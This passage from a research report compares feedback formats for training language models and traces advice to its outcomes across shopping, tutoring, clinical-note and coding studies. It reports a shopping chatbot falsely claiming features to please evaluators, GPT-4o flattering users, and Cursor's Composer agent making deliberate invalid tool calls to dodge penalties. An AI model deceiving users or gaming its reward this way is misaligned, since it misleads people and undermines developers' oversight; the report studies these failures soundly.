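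Comparisons took less work, at 85 hours, and led to better summaries. A reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, and its picks beat every model trained by SFT alone. This saves annotators' time but takes more computation, because the system must write 64 summaries for every post. Using both formats gave by far the best result, although the 50.8% comes from a separate round of judging. The model seems to have learned something from each format that it hadn't learned from the other.

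Scheurer and colleagues also had the model revise summaries without a critique, a control that CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment lacks. Judges preferred these revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions made with a critique. Equally good summaries would be preferred 50% of the time, so about two-thirds of the gain came from revision alone. The critiques did guide the revisions, raising the share that fixed the main fault from 31% to 50%.

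*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* later extended the method to programming. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* points out that one round of the same procedure, with a model writing the critiques, is the first step of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training an assistant to follow written principles.

### What critiques and edits cost

Two of these experiments timed their annotators.

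| Task | Seconds per item |
|---|---|
| Comparing two short summaries | 61.5 |
| Criticising one short summary | 182.5 |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 |
| Comparing two long answers | 419 |
| Comparing two long answers and marking passages with reasons | 455 |

The first three rows are from Scheurer and colleagues, and the last two are from CH-Wang and colleagues. A critique took three times as long as a comparison in the first experiment, but marking faults added only 9% to the time in the second. Reading time explains much of the difference, because anyone comparing two long answers already has to read both carefully and look for faults, and can then mark them quickly. But annotators made about ten highlights in the extra 36 seconds, which is less than four seconds each. That seems very fast for selecting a passage and ticking reasons, so a developer should time the task before budgeting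 for it.

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol produces preference pairs more than nine times as fast as plain comparisons. That overstates the benefit, since 277 stepwise pairs trained the model about as well as 1,303. Elo scores are a better measure. Comparisons raised the model's score by 82 points over no training, while stepwise edits raised it by 251 and took 9% more time per item. At face value, edits gave nearly three times the improvement per hour, but the intervals are so wide that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The paper quotes a gain from 1612 to 1634 for the extra time, which is the wrong comparison because the full rewrites that scored 1612 needed the same highlights.

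For summaries, the ranking by annotation time is different. Comparisons took a third of the time that critiques did and produced a better system, provided that the developer could generate 64 summaries per post. Scheurer and colleagues never used the comparisons to train the summariser itself, so the study doesn't show which format would produce the better summariser if it generated only one summary per post.

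None of these experiments shows how long a person takes to edit a long answer. Berger and colleagues and *HelpSteer3* do not report editing times, and CH-Wang and colleagues had the model do the rewriting. Each edited answer in *HelpSteer3* required at least four people, three to criticise it and one to edit it. The translators' corrections came from existing public datasets, so the researchers needed no new annotation for them.

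## Experiments that follow advice to its outcome

The judges in the labelling experiments compared texts without acting on them. When the shop owner scores "Raise all your prices by 10% next month" as soon as she reads it, her score is partly a guess about what will happen to her profit. Several studies have compared such judgements with what happened later, and one trained chatbots on judgements made after a simulated outcome.

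### The forecast hidden in a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this guess is a weak point of RLHF because the assistant can influence it. Suppose the owner would give the advice a 70% chance of working, but the assistant falsely adds that shops like hers almost always gain. Her estimate rises to 95%, which raises her rating but not her real chances, so training on that rating rewards the assistant for the false claim.

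Write $s$ for the facts that matter, such as whether her regular customers would accept higher prices, and $z$ for the owner's state of mind after the conversation. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the benefit she can expect if those are the facts and she acts on that state of mind. Liang and colleagues define two ways of averaging over the facts:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_z}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

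The foresight value uses the owner's beliefs $b_z$. The hindsight value uses the probabilities $P$ from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. The conversation affects $z$ in both formulas, as it should, because advice is meant to change what she does. But it changes how likely the facts seem only in the foresight value.

If a rise in profit counts as 1, the false sentence raises the foresight value from 0.70 to 0.95. The hindsight value doesn't change, as long as the world model never reads what the assistant wrote. When the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. The world model may still be wrong and put the chance at 60%, but the assistant can't raise that estimate by sounding confident.

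In hindsight simulation, a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, the world model generates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback.

How far ahead the evaluator needs to see depends on how much later events matter. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, what happens after step $N$ can change the difference in value between two pieces of advice by at most

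$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 6.6 after three months and 0.7 after two years, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 10. The owner's three months of sales figures could therefore leave out most of what matters, such as regular customers who gradually stop coming over the following year.

### An online shop where every outcome is known

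The main experiment used a chatbot for an imaginary online shop. The customer chooses among three products of one type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees a table of the features, some of which are marked as unspecified, while the customer has to ask. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The utility of the customer's decision is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it meets the requirement} \end{cases}$$

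where $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement.

In one test, a table listed three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, with utilities of 1 and 0.77 for the buyer, respectively. The third cost \$1,010, and the table didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the third television had 8K resolution, so the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the \$1,438 television.

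Because the table covers all three products, the researchers can calculate what the customer would have got from each choice, which nobody can do for the shop owner's prices.

Both kinds of training used comparisons, so the experiment tests when people should judge, not whether they should rate or compare. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who consulted the chatbots of two shops and said which service was more satisfactory. It gave immediate feedback without knowing the outcome, and hindsight feedback after learning something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

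After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, much worse than if every customer had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, utility was 0.18. With DPO, utility was −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight feedback. Immediate feedback did more harm under reinforcement learning, perhaps because a model that keeps generating new answers during training has more chances to find false claims that please the evaluator.

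The world model didn't have to be very good. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model reduced utility under reinforcement learning only from 0.18 to 0.12.

The effects also spread beyond shopping, although all the training conversations were about products. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

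### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight feedback. They randomly assigned ten people to each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

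| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, and the 0.05 gap was well within the margin of error. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After the outcome, the ratings were more than a point apart. Immediate ratings correlated with utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the other.

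Because the shoppers were randomly assigned, these gaps are due to the chatbots rather than to differences between the shoppers. No group used the untrained model, so the study doesn't show whether training on immediate feedback made the chatbot worse than it was before. The evidence that it did comes from the simulations, in which utility fell as training went on.

Llama-3.1-70B supplied all the training feedback in place of people. To check whether it was a fair substitute, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten cases are too few to establish close agreement, since an evaluator that matches the majority only 80% of the time would match it in all ten about one time in nine. Majority votes also don't show how much individuals differ.

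### What a simulated outcome can miss

A world model can look up whether a television has 8K resolution in a table, but to simulate the effect of a price rise, it would have to predict how customers and competing shops respond. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a language model may not be enough to simulate long chains of cause and effect.

The assistant can also exploit a mistake in the world model without influencing the model. If the simulation overestimates the benefits of raising prices, an assistant trained on the simulated outcomes will learn to recommend raising them, even if it words the advice honestly. The evaluator still remembers the conversation, so a pleasant tone may earn a better judgement than the outcome deserves.

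A mistake can stay hidden in hindsight even when the outcome is correct. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at \$770 and \$950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the \$950 machine did. The customer bought that one and got a utility of 0.81. Learning that its racks were adjustable wouldn't reveal the error, because the customer didn't know that the cheaper machine had them too.

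The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator full information. They found that satisfaction and utility then rose together, although no such information exists for a real shop's prices.

### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up an earlier study in which experts scored proposals for research on language models. Researchers had written some of the proposals, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Among other qualities, the experts scored each proposal's expected effectiveness from 1 to 10, which is a human outcome prediction. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, spending 103 hours on average. Other experts then scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had written the proposals.

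| Score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI-written ideas scored higher than the human-written ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects these final gaps could be due to chance. The AI-written ideas' scores fell more than the human-written ideas' did, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure. A reward model trained on the early scores would have learned to prefer the AI-written ideas, even though they turned out no better once carried out.

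The experts predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but they had little success in picking out which ideas would work. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. However, with only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, a true correlation of almost 0.5 is still possible in both groups.

Reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption, so some of the early scores weren't forecasts. The later reviewers also had more to criticise, such as missing comparisons with other methods, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the results were disappointing. The people carrying out six of the AI ideas replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

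Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to researchers within the topics each researcher had chosen, which makes the comparison between human and AI ideas fair. Random assignment doesn't show how a particular idea would have turned out if a different researcher had carried it out. The experiments provided the counterfactual for effectiveness, because a researcher can run the new method and an established one on the same test questions.

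One proposal is to train a model to predict an idea's effectiveness, using the measured outcomes of past projects as labels instead of experts' forecasts. The model's predictions would then serve as a reward.

### Good forecasts of time, wrong forecasts of the difference

The shop owner needs two forecasts, one for following the advice and one for ignoring it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, collected both in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to be done with AI allowed or not allowed.

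The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%, even though the researchers offered them more money for closer forecasts.

Yet the programmers' forecasts were informative about how long a task would take. Their correlation with actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. A correlation stays the same if every forecast is too low by the same factor, so it can be high even when the forecast effect of AI has the wrong sign. A developer who trains an assistant on the difference between the 70% and 55% forecasts could have the same problem, because evaluators might know which shops are likely to do well and still be wrong about whether the advice helps.

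Even after the study, the programmers mistakenly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had seen the outcome of each task under only one condition, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken under the other. The shoppers could correct their judgement because they learned a fact about the product, but the programmers needed to know what would have happened under the other condition.

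Randomization made that comparison possible across many tasks. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers reported their own times, although the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings. The study measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025 and people working on large projects they had known for years, so it is weak evidence about today's tools.

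METR (2026) ran a follow-up starting in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to reduce task time by 18% for programmers from the original study (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many programmers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Assigning tasks by coin flip still made the submitted tasks comparable, but the study couldn't measure AI's effect on the tasks people held back. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from joining.

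The better a tool or piece of advice seems, the fewer people will agree to go without it for a trial. Surveys avoid that problem by asking people to imagine the comparison. Participants in a later survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the increase in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time.

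### Personal advice and later well-being

People may readily follow advice without benefiting from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, and it had been temporarily lower just after the conversation.

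Even in the control group, 59.5% of participants reported following advice from the chatbot, so counting how many people follow an assistant's suggestions would be a poor measure of whether those suggestions help. Participants were also no less likely to follow high-stakes advice than low-stakes advice.

The random assignment shows the effect of discussing a problem instead of a hobby, but not the effect of following the advice, because participants chose whether to follow it. It also doesn't show whether both conversations were better than none. General well-being is too broad to measure the effect of one short conversation well, since good advice about a sore back might help the back without making someone noticeably happier.

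The wording of the prompt made some difference. Participants whose chatbot had personal information about them followed its advice slightly more often than those who received less personal advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and they later reported higher well-being. Some advice may therefore be more useful than other advice.

A purpose-built app that students used repeatedly had small benefits. In the randomised trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness and the sense of belonging changed more favourably among students with the app, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. Early reactions can also be a poor guide to the effects of repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users made them feel better in the moment than an AI designed to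 avoid one. That advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and the users' psychosocial health didn't improve.

Trust in an adviser may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make an incentivised donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or, as a comparison, receiving no advice. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. The experiment recorded what people decided, but it can't show which decision was better for them.

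Advice can affect more than the problem the user asked about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. The study measured how satisfied people were with their social lives and how well they felt other people understood them, outcomes that someone rating a single helpful answer has little reason to consider.

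### Tutors trained on predicted answers

Teaching looks like an easier case for training on outcomes, because a student's next answer arrives within minutes and is often clearly right or wrong. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used predictions of that answer to train a mathematics tutor. A language model called LLMKT read the conversation and estimated the probability $y$ that the student would answer correctly after a particular reply from the tutor. GPT-4o scored the reply's teaching quality $q$, for example whether it gave a useful hint without giving away the solution. The combined score was

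$$\lambda y + (1-\lambda)q$$

with both parts scaled from 0 to 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$. Two replies became a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1. DPO then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 9,662 such pairs.

The trained tutor's replies had a predicted success rate of 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. Its teaching score was almost the same as GPT-4o's. But LLMKT both made these predictions and supplied the training signal, so the tutor may partly have learned to write replies that LLMKT rates highly.

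This prediction is easier to influence than the outcomes in the shopping experiment, because LLMKT reads the tutor's reply. A tutor can also raise the student's real chance of success by asking an easier question. In a problem about profit from strawberries, the trained tutor asked for \$50 divided by 2, and the predicted success rate was 84%. GPT-4o asked for the total profit, and the predicted rate was 59%. The easier question may be good teaching for a student who is stuck, but a correct answer to it doesn't show that the student can solve the next problem alone. The teaching score is meant to stop the tutor from making everything too easy.

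No real students took part, even in the training conversations, where people played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. LLMKT could predict the student's response to every possible tutor reply from the same point, so the replies could be compared without random assignment. No one has tested whether students would learn more from the trained tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of this research, describes later methods that predict further ahead by simulating the rest of the lesson.

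Two university students also predicted outcomes at 50 points in the conversations, ranking three possible replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest. But the correlation between their rankings was only 0.06, which means they put a pair of replies in the same order about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Their predictions can't be checked without real answers from students.

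### Human forecasts as training labels

None of these studies trains a model on people's predictions of outcomes. Si and colleagues used such predictions only to evaluate ideas, Scarlatos and colleagues used them only to evaluate replies, and Becker and colleagues used them to measure expectations and adjust for task difficulty. The tutor learned from a program's predictions, and the shopping chatbot learned from a simulated customer's judgements after simulated outcomes. The success of hindsight training is therefore not evidence that human forecasts would make better labels than ratings.

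Asking for an explicit forecast instead of a rating wouldn't remove the weakness Liang and colleagues identified. A customer who believes a \$1,010 television has 8K resolution will predict that she'll be happy with it, just as she would give the chatbot a high rating. But a developer could correct her forecasts once enough outcomes were known.

It might also help to show evaluators the assistant's recommendation but not its arguments. An evaluator could see only a shop owner's plan to raise her prices by 10% and independent facts about the shop, then forecast her profit with and without the change. This would imitate a world model that isn't given the assistant's answer. But it would also hide any true and useful information in the answer, and it wouldn't help with errors like those of the programmers, who misjudged the effect of AI without anyone persuading them.

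In a direct test, one group of evaluators would rate a set of answers and another would forecast the results of following them. The developer would train one assistant on the ratings and another on the forecasts, randomly assign shop owners to the two assistants and compare profits three months later. Like the trial of an edited answer, this could take more than a thousand shops for each assistant. It would cost less to start with tasks that have quick, measurable outcomes, such as a student's score on a test the next day.

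## Evidence from systems in use

People who use an AI system for their own work give feedback as a by-product of using it. A shop owner, for example, might edit the system's pricing advice because she needs a plan she can use. The developer can't choose which answers users respond to and often has to guess why they responded.

| Format | What it looks like in a product |
|---|---|
| Rating | A click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
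| Comparison | A choice between two answers shown side by side |
| Outcome prediction | None of the products below asks for one, though accepting a suggestion implies that the user expects it to work |
| Hindsight feedback | Code that the user keeps or later removes |
| Critique | A follow-up message such as "I said YES or NO only" |
| Edit | A doctor's corrections to a drafted note |

### Doctors' corrections

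Some doctors use software that records a visit and drafts a note, which they correct before it goes into the patient's record. These doctors need the corrected text themselves, unlike the paid annotators who edited answers for *HelpSteer3*. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained a small model on corrected notes from seven physicians.

Many of the corrections were the kind a developer would want. When one patient reported more chest pain, the draft read only "chest pain", and the corrected note read "Confirms chest pain." When another patient reported none, the same draft became "Denies chest pain." The model could have got both right from the conversation.

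Yao and colleagues' method compares the draft with the corrected note word by word. Training makes the words the clinician kept or added more likely and uses the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is a word's probability, to make each deleted word less likely. DPO lowers the probability of the whole draft relative to the correction, even though most of the draft's words were fine. In a test with GPT-2, the word-by-word method scored 0.394 for overlap with the corrected notes, compared with 0.379 for DPO.

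This method treats every word that clinicians added as right, and Yao and colleagues describe the words that clinicians left alone as "human-verified". In their ethics statement, though, they warn that an edit may reflect personal preference instead of an error, and that developers need to tell the two apart. The statement doesn't include a third possibility, that the clinician used information the model couldn't have had. Measuring overlap with corrected notes can't reveal this problem, because a model that invents a detail scores higher if the clinician happened to add the same one.

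### Edits that add what the model couldn't know

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters from a note-writing product used across more than 50 medical specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the notes had at least one edit adding information that the model's input didn't support.

A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing such an edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters and judged 80% of them to be correctly flagged, which gives an estimate of 45.6% ($0.57 \times 0.80$). With only 20 reviewed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 54%. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any such notes the model missed.

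Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by three questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change medical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: a paragraph becomes bullet points |
| Does the model's input support the change? | Grounded: adds a consultation that the earlier notes mention | Ungrounded: adds a lab result that the model never saw |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global: corrects the name of the intensive care unit | Personal: uses a preferred abbreviation |

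The second question applies only to clinical edits. An ungrounded edit can be true and may improve the patient's record, but it is a bad training target because the model can't infer from its input when to write the same thing.

Suppose that 40% of clinicians add a normal potassium result to notes like these and 10% add a low one, and that the model never sees the results. The SFT loss is lowest when the model writes each result as often as the clinicians do. A model that samples at those rates will state a potassium result in half of its notes, and about a third of those results will be wrong if the patients' real results have the same four-to-one split. As a training target, the shop owner's edit has the same flaw. She hadn't told the assistant about the shop across the street, so SFT on her edit teaches it to single out a product for no reason.

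### Training on raw and filtered edits

There is no public dataset of real edits to clinical notes, so Jeong and colleagues tested the effects of training on semi-synthetic ones. Three small language models read a patient's earlier notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, and drafted a summary of the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for the same patient, so the facts it added came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners judged a sample of 25 edits and found all of them reasonable.

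The simulated edits were probably much heavier than real ones. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, they lengthened the average draft from 107 words to 305, whereas the real corrections that Yao and colleagues collected changed about 6% of the text. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm from training on real edits.

GPT-5.5 also served as the tagger, which splits each edited summary into separate edits and classifies them. The researchers filtered out ungrounded edits by removing the text those edits had added and restoring the text they had deleted. They then trained the models with SFT. The table shows automatic measures for Qwen. Coverage is the share of details in the clinician's summary that the model's summary also includes, counting only details that the earlier notes support. Support is the share of the model's claims that those notes back up.

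| Training data | Coverage | Support | Accuracy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.331 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.340 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| All of them undone | 0.325 | 0.880 | 3.32 |
| All of them undone, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the tagger | 0.299 | 0.835 | 2.85 |

Unfiltered edits nearly doubled coverage but made the summaries much less faithful to the notes. Filtering kept almost all of the gain in coverage and removed most of the loss in faithfulness. Filtering worked less well when a model other than GPT-5.5 did the tagging, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had written the edits and could recognise its own additions more easily.

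Nurse practitioners also compared the trained and untrained models' summaries of ten hospital stays, judging only how well the notes supported them. They found the untrained model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases and worse in two. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the ten cases are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the automatic measures. When ungrounded edits were filtered out before training, the trained model was better than the untrained one in three cases, equal in six and worse in one.

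Training on summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch also made all three models less faithful. The harm therefore comes from imitating people who know more than the model, and can affect demonstrations as much as edits. The experiment didn't include DPO, but a preference pair made from an ungrounded edit would also mark the text with the unexplained detail as better.

The tagger agreed with experts on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases (75%), and on whether it was grounded in 75–80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. It agreed on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%). The sample contained about equal numbers of edits with each tag, so random guessing would have done about as well. This question was also hard for the experts, who were unanimous on only 64% of the edits. Also filtering out edits tagged as personal gave mixed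 results. The nurse practitioners found the model trained on the remaining edits better grounded than the untrained one in five cases and worse in four.

### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

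OpenAI had considered the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score is multiplied by 0.1 and added to the main score, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.75 to 0.69. If it is multiplied by 0.5 instead, the flattering answer does, 1.05 to 0.95, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

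The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects. Based on its account, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but we can't tell how much.

The tests before release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions, which it measured partly by the same kind of clicks that had helped train the model, so the test had the same weakness as the training signal. Immediate ratings were also misleading in the shopping experiment. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

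### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors record whether a programmer uses a suggestion. Cursor Tab, for example, predicts a programmer's next change and displays it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they train the model on these responses. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

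$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The model improved mostly by showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want, which a higher acceptance rate alone wouldn't show.

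Rejections are harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compared versions by whether the agent's edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages. Lasting edits are closer to hindsight feedback than acceptance is, because the programmer has had time to find out whether the code works. After training, the measure of lasting edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied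 messages fell by 3.13%. The report gives no margins of error. The agent's response time also fell by 10.3%, so users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

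### Follow-up messages

A user who is unhappy with an answer often says so in the next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback in users' messages in two public collections of conversations. More than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

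Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, with or without showing it the complaint, and trained smaller models on those answers. Using the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on longer, more detailed ones. For example, when Mistral-7B was trained on WildChat conversations, using the complaint raised its score from 5.77 to 6.32 on the short questions but lowered it from 51.7 to 31.8 on the longer ones. Training on new answers to randomly chosen prompts gave a score of 56.2 on the longer questions, so choosing prompts that had drawn complaints didn't help there either.

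This is probably because a complaint often mentions something the user wanted but left out of the first message. As with an ungrounded edit, training then rewards the model for satisfying a request it hasn't received. Users in the longer test had mostly spelled out what they wanted, so guessing at what else they wanted made the answers worse. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no rewritten answers. The model computes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the original answer twice, once from the conversation $x$ alone and once with the user's next message $o$ added to the prompt. The training signal for that token is

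$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Suppose the model gives "water" a 60% chance after "YES," but a 6% chance when the complaint is included in its context. Then $A_i$ is −2.3, and training makes "water" less likely there. A follow-up that changes the subject should leave the probabilities nearly the same, so it has little effect on training.

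Four small models were trained on 14,000 conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These scores come from benchmarks, so it isn't known whether the people who had complained would have preferred the new answers.

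This method can also penalise the model for lacking information it couldn't have had. If the shop owner replies that the shop across the street sells everything except coffee, the words "all your prices" become less likely in hindsight. Training then penalises those words, although nothing in her question made them unreasonable.

### Who responds, and to what

Most people never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose an answer pleases 6,000 of its 10,000 readers. If 1% of the pleased readers and 3% of the others click, the developer sees 60 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, so only a third of the clicks are positive even though 60% of readers were pleased.

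This would do little harm if it affected every answer equally. But suppose a second answer pleases the same number of people and also flatters them, so 2% of the pleased readers click thumbs-up. It gets 120 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, and a reward model learns to score it higher than the first. More clicks won't correct the mistake, because the proportions stay the same.

Praise in conversations can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request, and some used praise to encourage it to do something harmful. Training on all praised answers would reward the model for complying with such requests.

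A user's silence is even harder to interpret. In the dataset that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations ended after the first answer. Some of those users had what they needed and others gave up, but the method can't use either group's conversations.

An unedited text isn't necessarily good either. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts have a serious fault, and users notice and fix half of them. If they edit nothing else, 10 of the 90 drafts they leave alone are still faulty. Real users may notice fewer than half of the faults, as unaided readers did in Saunders and colleagues' test with planted flaws. Users may also leave a fault because fixing it isn't worth their time, or discard a draft that is too bad to edit.

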